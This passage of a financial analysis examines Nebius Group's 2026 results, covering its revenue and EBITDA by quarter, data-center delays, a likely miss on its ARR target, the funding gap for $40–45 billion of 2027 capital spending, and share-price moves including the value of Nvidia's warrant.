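| Revenue | $3.0 billion to $3.4 billion | Same range | Low end of the range |
| ARR in December | $7 billion to $9 billion | $3 billion reached by the end of June | At most about $4.6 billion, by the estimate below |
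| Capital expenditure | $16 billion to $20 billion | $20 billion to $25 billion | About $27 billion |
| Contracted power at the end of the year | More than 3 GW | More than 4 GW, then 5 GW in August | 5 GW, of which 4 GW secured |

Volozh raised the spending forecast on the 13 May results call. "Everything we build, we sell," he told investors, according to Miami Herald's *Nebius CEO raised its 2026 capex guidance*. In August the company kept that forecast and said it would add more than a gigawatt of capacity each year from 2027, Webull reported.

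Nebius also became more profitable before equipment costs. EconoTimes' *Nebius Reports $980.8 Million in Q3 Revenue, Up 68% From Q2* (2026) is the source of the third-quarter figures below. The first-quarter adjusted EBITDA is the nine-month total in Telecompaper's *Nebius revenue jumps 571 percent to USD 981 million in Q3* minus the second- and third-quarter amounts.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Adjusted EBITDA | Adjusted EBITDA as a share of revenue |
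|---|---|---|---|
| First | $399 million | $130 million | 32% |
| Second | $582 million | $236 million | 41% |
| Third | $981 million | $466 million | 47% |

In February Nebius forecast about 40% for the year, and it achieved 42% over the first nine months. Analysts had expected third-quarter revenue of about $907.5 million and adjusted EBITDA of $357.4 million, according to 金融界's *股价跳水！Nebius(NBIS.US)全年营收指引不及预期、明年资本开支指引超400亿美元，难缓AI支出融资担忧* (2026). Nebius comfortably beat both figures.

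Nebius also made an operating profit of $50.4 million in the quarter, after losing $128 million in the first. It would almost certainly have made an operating loss without the accounting change it announced in February. Under the old four-year schedule, equipment depreciation would have been about a quarter higher, which would have erased the profit if the reported depreciation was more than about $200 million in the quarter. Depreciation had already reached that level in the first quarter, when Nebius owned far fewer chips.

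Nebius lost $37.5 million in the quarter, after interest of $112.5 million and a $49.5 million charge for persuading noteholders to convert early. It reported a profit of $393.3 million for the nine months, but that included a $780.6 million gain from revaluing its stakes in other companies.

### The delays and the missed ARR target

Some of the capacity that Nebius expected in late 2026 will not arrive until the first half of 2027. ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд и безубыточность* (2026) reported that the delays affect space in other companies' data centers, including later phases of the New Jersey project built for Microsoft. A German report, *Bauverzug* (2026), attributed the delays to missing power connections. Nebius said the affected customer contracts remain in force.

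Analysts had expected revenue of about $3.37 billion for the year, $370 million above the low end of the company's range. At its full rate, the Microsoft contract alone would bring in $370 million in five or six weeks, so a short delay could account for the whole shortfall. The disappointment came partly from rising expectations. After the February results, analysts had expected only $3.13 billion, according to Earnings Whispers' *Nebius Group N.V. Cl A Misses* (2026).

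The effect on ARR is more serious. Nebius had revenue of $1.96 billion in the first nine months, so a total of $3.0 billion for the year would leave $1.04 billion for the fourth quarter, only 6% more than in the third. If October and November each matched or exceeded the third quarter's monthly average of $327 million, December's revenue could be no more than about $385 million. Multiplying that by 12 gives a maximum ARR of about $4.6 billion.

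Even if revenue reached $3.1 billion, the same calculation would give an ARR of at most $5.8 billion. To reach $7 billion in December, Nebius would need about $3.2 billion in revenue for the year, which is the middle of its forecast range rather than the low end. Management may be cautious after one disappointment, but if its revenue forecast is right, Nebius will miss the ARR target by a wide margin. The price Nvidia paid in March valued all of Nebius's shares at $24.0 billion, or 2.7 to 3.4 times the forecast ARR. If ARR is $4.6 billion, the multiple is more than five.

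Weak demand does not seem to be the cause. Nebius said it had signed contracts worth more than $12 billion since the start of the third quarter. The large American software companies Databricks, Datadog, Palantir and Snowflake signed multi-year agreements for the first time. Prices also rose, with third-quarter deals bringing in more than $25 million per megawatt a year, compared with roughly $12 million for the Microsoft contract if it uses all 300 megawatts planned in Vineland.

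The company's accounts show only part of the $12 billion. Contracted revenue that Nebius had yet to earn rose from $37.5 billion at the end of June to $38.7 billion at the end of September. Adding back the quarter's revenue of almost $1 billion suggests only a little over $2 billion of new contracts by then. Nebius presumably signed most of the rest in October and early November, though it may also leave some agreements out of the accounting total.

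### Spending of $40 billion to $45 billion in 2027

Nebius forecasts 2027 revenue of $12 billion to $13 billion, about four times as much as in 2026, and expects to break even before tax in the fourth quarter of 2027. At $25 million per megawatt, revenue of $12.5 billion would require an average of 500 active megawatts over the year. At the Microsoft contract's lower rate, it would require more than a gigawatt. Actual revenue will depend on how much of the capacity is under older contracts and how early in 2027 the delayed sites open.

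Nebius first has to pay for the rest of its 2026 spending. It spent $15.4 billion in the first nine months, which leaves about $11.6 billion for the last quarter, over 50% more than in the third. It had $7.4 billion in cash at the end of September. Management expected customer prepayments of about $10 billion for the year, and roughly $7.8 billion seems to have arrived by then, judging by the increase in deferred revenue. The remaining prepayments and a quarter's adjusted EBITDA might add $2.7 billion. That would leave Nebius about $1.5 billion short by the end of December even if it spent all its cash, so it would need further loans or more time to pay its suppliers.

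Volozh told shareholders that prepayments and loans secured on contracts with investment-grade customers would cover 75% to 85% of capital expenditure in 2027. Prepayments alone should reach $17 billion to $20 billion. The table shows the best and worst combinations of those figures.

| For 2027 | Smaller gap | Larger gap |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | $40 billion | $45 billion |
| Share that prepayments and secured loans cover | 85% | 75% |
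| Customer prepayments | $20.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Secured loans needed to reach that share | $14.0 billion | $16.8 billion |
| Amount still to find | $6.0 billion | $11.3 billion |

Nebius would therefore have to borrow around 20 times as much against its chips and contracts as it did in July. At July's interest rate, it would pay about $1 billion a year in interest, or roughly 8% of its forecast revenue, once it had drawn all the loans. Lenders wanted more of the July loan than Nebius offered, but that loan was small and the chips were already running. Banks may be less willing to lend on sites that are late or unfinished.

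Reports differ on what the 75% to 85% includes. ServerNews reported that it also counts the company's own cash, while 金融界 listed only prepayments and secured loans. If cash is included, Nebius needs somewhat less secured borrowing, but it can't use the same cash to fill the remaining gap.

Cash from operations could cover part of the gaps in the last row. If adjusted EBITDA stayed at 42% of revenue, it would be about $5.3 billion in 2027, close to the smaller gap. But customers will have paid some of that revenue in advance, so it will bring in less new cash, and Nebius also has to pay interest out of its earnings. The company will probably still need several billion dollars from unsecured debt, share sales or its stakes in other companies.

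Recent contracts lend some support to the forecast for prepayments. Nebius said that for third-quarter contracts meeting certain criteria, prepayments covered more than 100% of the related capital expenditure, compared with 50–60% in the second quarter. A customer who pays that much in advance is in effect buying the equipment for Nebius, which keeps it when the contract ends. But the expected prepayments equal only 38–50% of planned spending for 2027, so much of that spending must be for older contracts with smaller advances or for capacity that nobody has yet reserved.

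Nebius also estimated that comparable contracts of one to three years now earn back the cost of their equipment in 19 months, down from 22. At $25 million per megawatt a year, 19 months of revenue is about $40 million, close to the cost per megawatt implied by the company's figures for Independence. The estimate counts revenue rather than profit, so the actual payback takes longer. A one-year contract ends well before then, and Nebius must find another customer at a good price.

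### The shares from August to December

Investors had seen warnings of delays before November. On 10 August the brokerage DA Davidson cut its share price target from $250 to $175 because of construction delays in Vineland, according to Prior (2026). Two days later Nebius published its second-quarter results, and the shares rose 34%. SiliconANGLE's *Nebius shares jump 34% on continued AI infrastructure demand* (2026) attributed the jump to demand for AI computing. Revenue had beaten analysts' expectations by only about 5%, so the higher target for contracted power and the company's confidence about future orders probably mattered more.

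The shares then fell in October and much of November. ServerNews reported that investors were selling shares in CoreWeave, Oracle and other heavily indebted AI companies because they expected American interest rates to rise. Nebius was more exposed to that concern than in March because it had borrowed heavily. Its long-term debt was $14.0 billion at the end of September, compared with total debt of $4.1 billion at the start of the year.

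东方财富网's *新云厂商Nebius下调营收预期 巨额资本开支引发市场担忧 股价重挫20%* (2026) reported that Nebius shares fell as much as 20% during trading on 12 November. It attributed the fall to the weaker revenue forecast and doubts about how Nebius would fund its spending and what return it would earn. FinanzNachrichten's *Nebius - warum die Aktie fällt* (2026) put the day's loss at nearly 17%.

The table shows the share price and the value of the 21.1 million shares covered by Nvidia's warrant, for which Nvidia paid $2 billion. The mid-August price comes from InTickers' *Nebius Group N.V. (NBIS) Stock Analysis*. The last two rows are based on EconoTimes' *Nebius Shares Gain 11% Thursday as Five-Day Advance Hits 23%* (2026).

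| Date in 2026 | Share price | Value of the warrant shares |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March, the day before the deal | $96.43 | $2.0 billion |
| 17 March, after the Meta contract | $116.33 | $2.5 billion |
| 22 June, the record | $299.86 | $6.3 billion |
| Mid-August | $254.24 | $5.4 billion |
| Late November | About $92 | $1.9 billion |
| 3 December | $113.47 | $2.4 billion |

Nvidia could not sell before 11 September, so it could not have taken its profit at the June or August prices. At the December price, its gain was about $390 million.

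The fall in the share price also makes the 2027 funding plan harder to carry out. To raise $6 billion to $11.3 billion, Nebius would have had to sell 24 million to 44 million shares at the mid-August price. At $113.47, it would have to sell 53 million to 99 million. The upper figure is about a third of the company, counting the shares under Nvidia's warrant and those Nebius issued to noteholders who converted early.

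By early December, analysts disagreed about how much the delays mattered. *Nebius-Aktie knickt nach Kurssprung ein* (2026) reported that the brokerage Rosenblatt kept its buy recommendation and saw the delay to Microsoft's data center as a minor setback. The article also warned that a risk remains because of a clause in the contract, presumably the one that lets Microsoft cancel capacity that arrives too late. Scott (2026) reported that Vineland residents filed a federal class action on 2 December over generators at the campus. A court order could delay the site further, but the case had only just begun.

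At $113.47, the shares were about 1% above their price on the day of the Nvidia deal, but investors valued the whole business much more highly. The shares, including those owed to Nvidia, were worth about $33 billion. Adding long-term debt and subtracting cash gives an enterprise value of about $40 billion, up from $24.5 billion at the price Nvidia paid. The $40 billion was a little over three times forecast revenue for 2027. In March, when Nebius had not yet missed a major target, buyers had paid nearly eight times forecast revenue for 2026.
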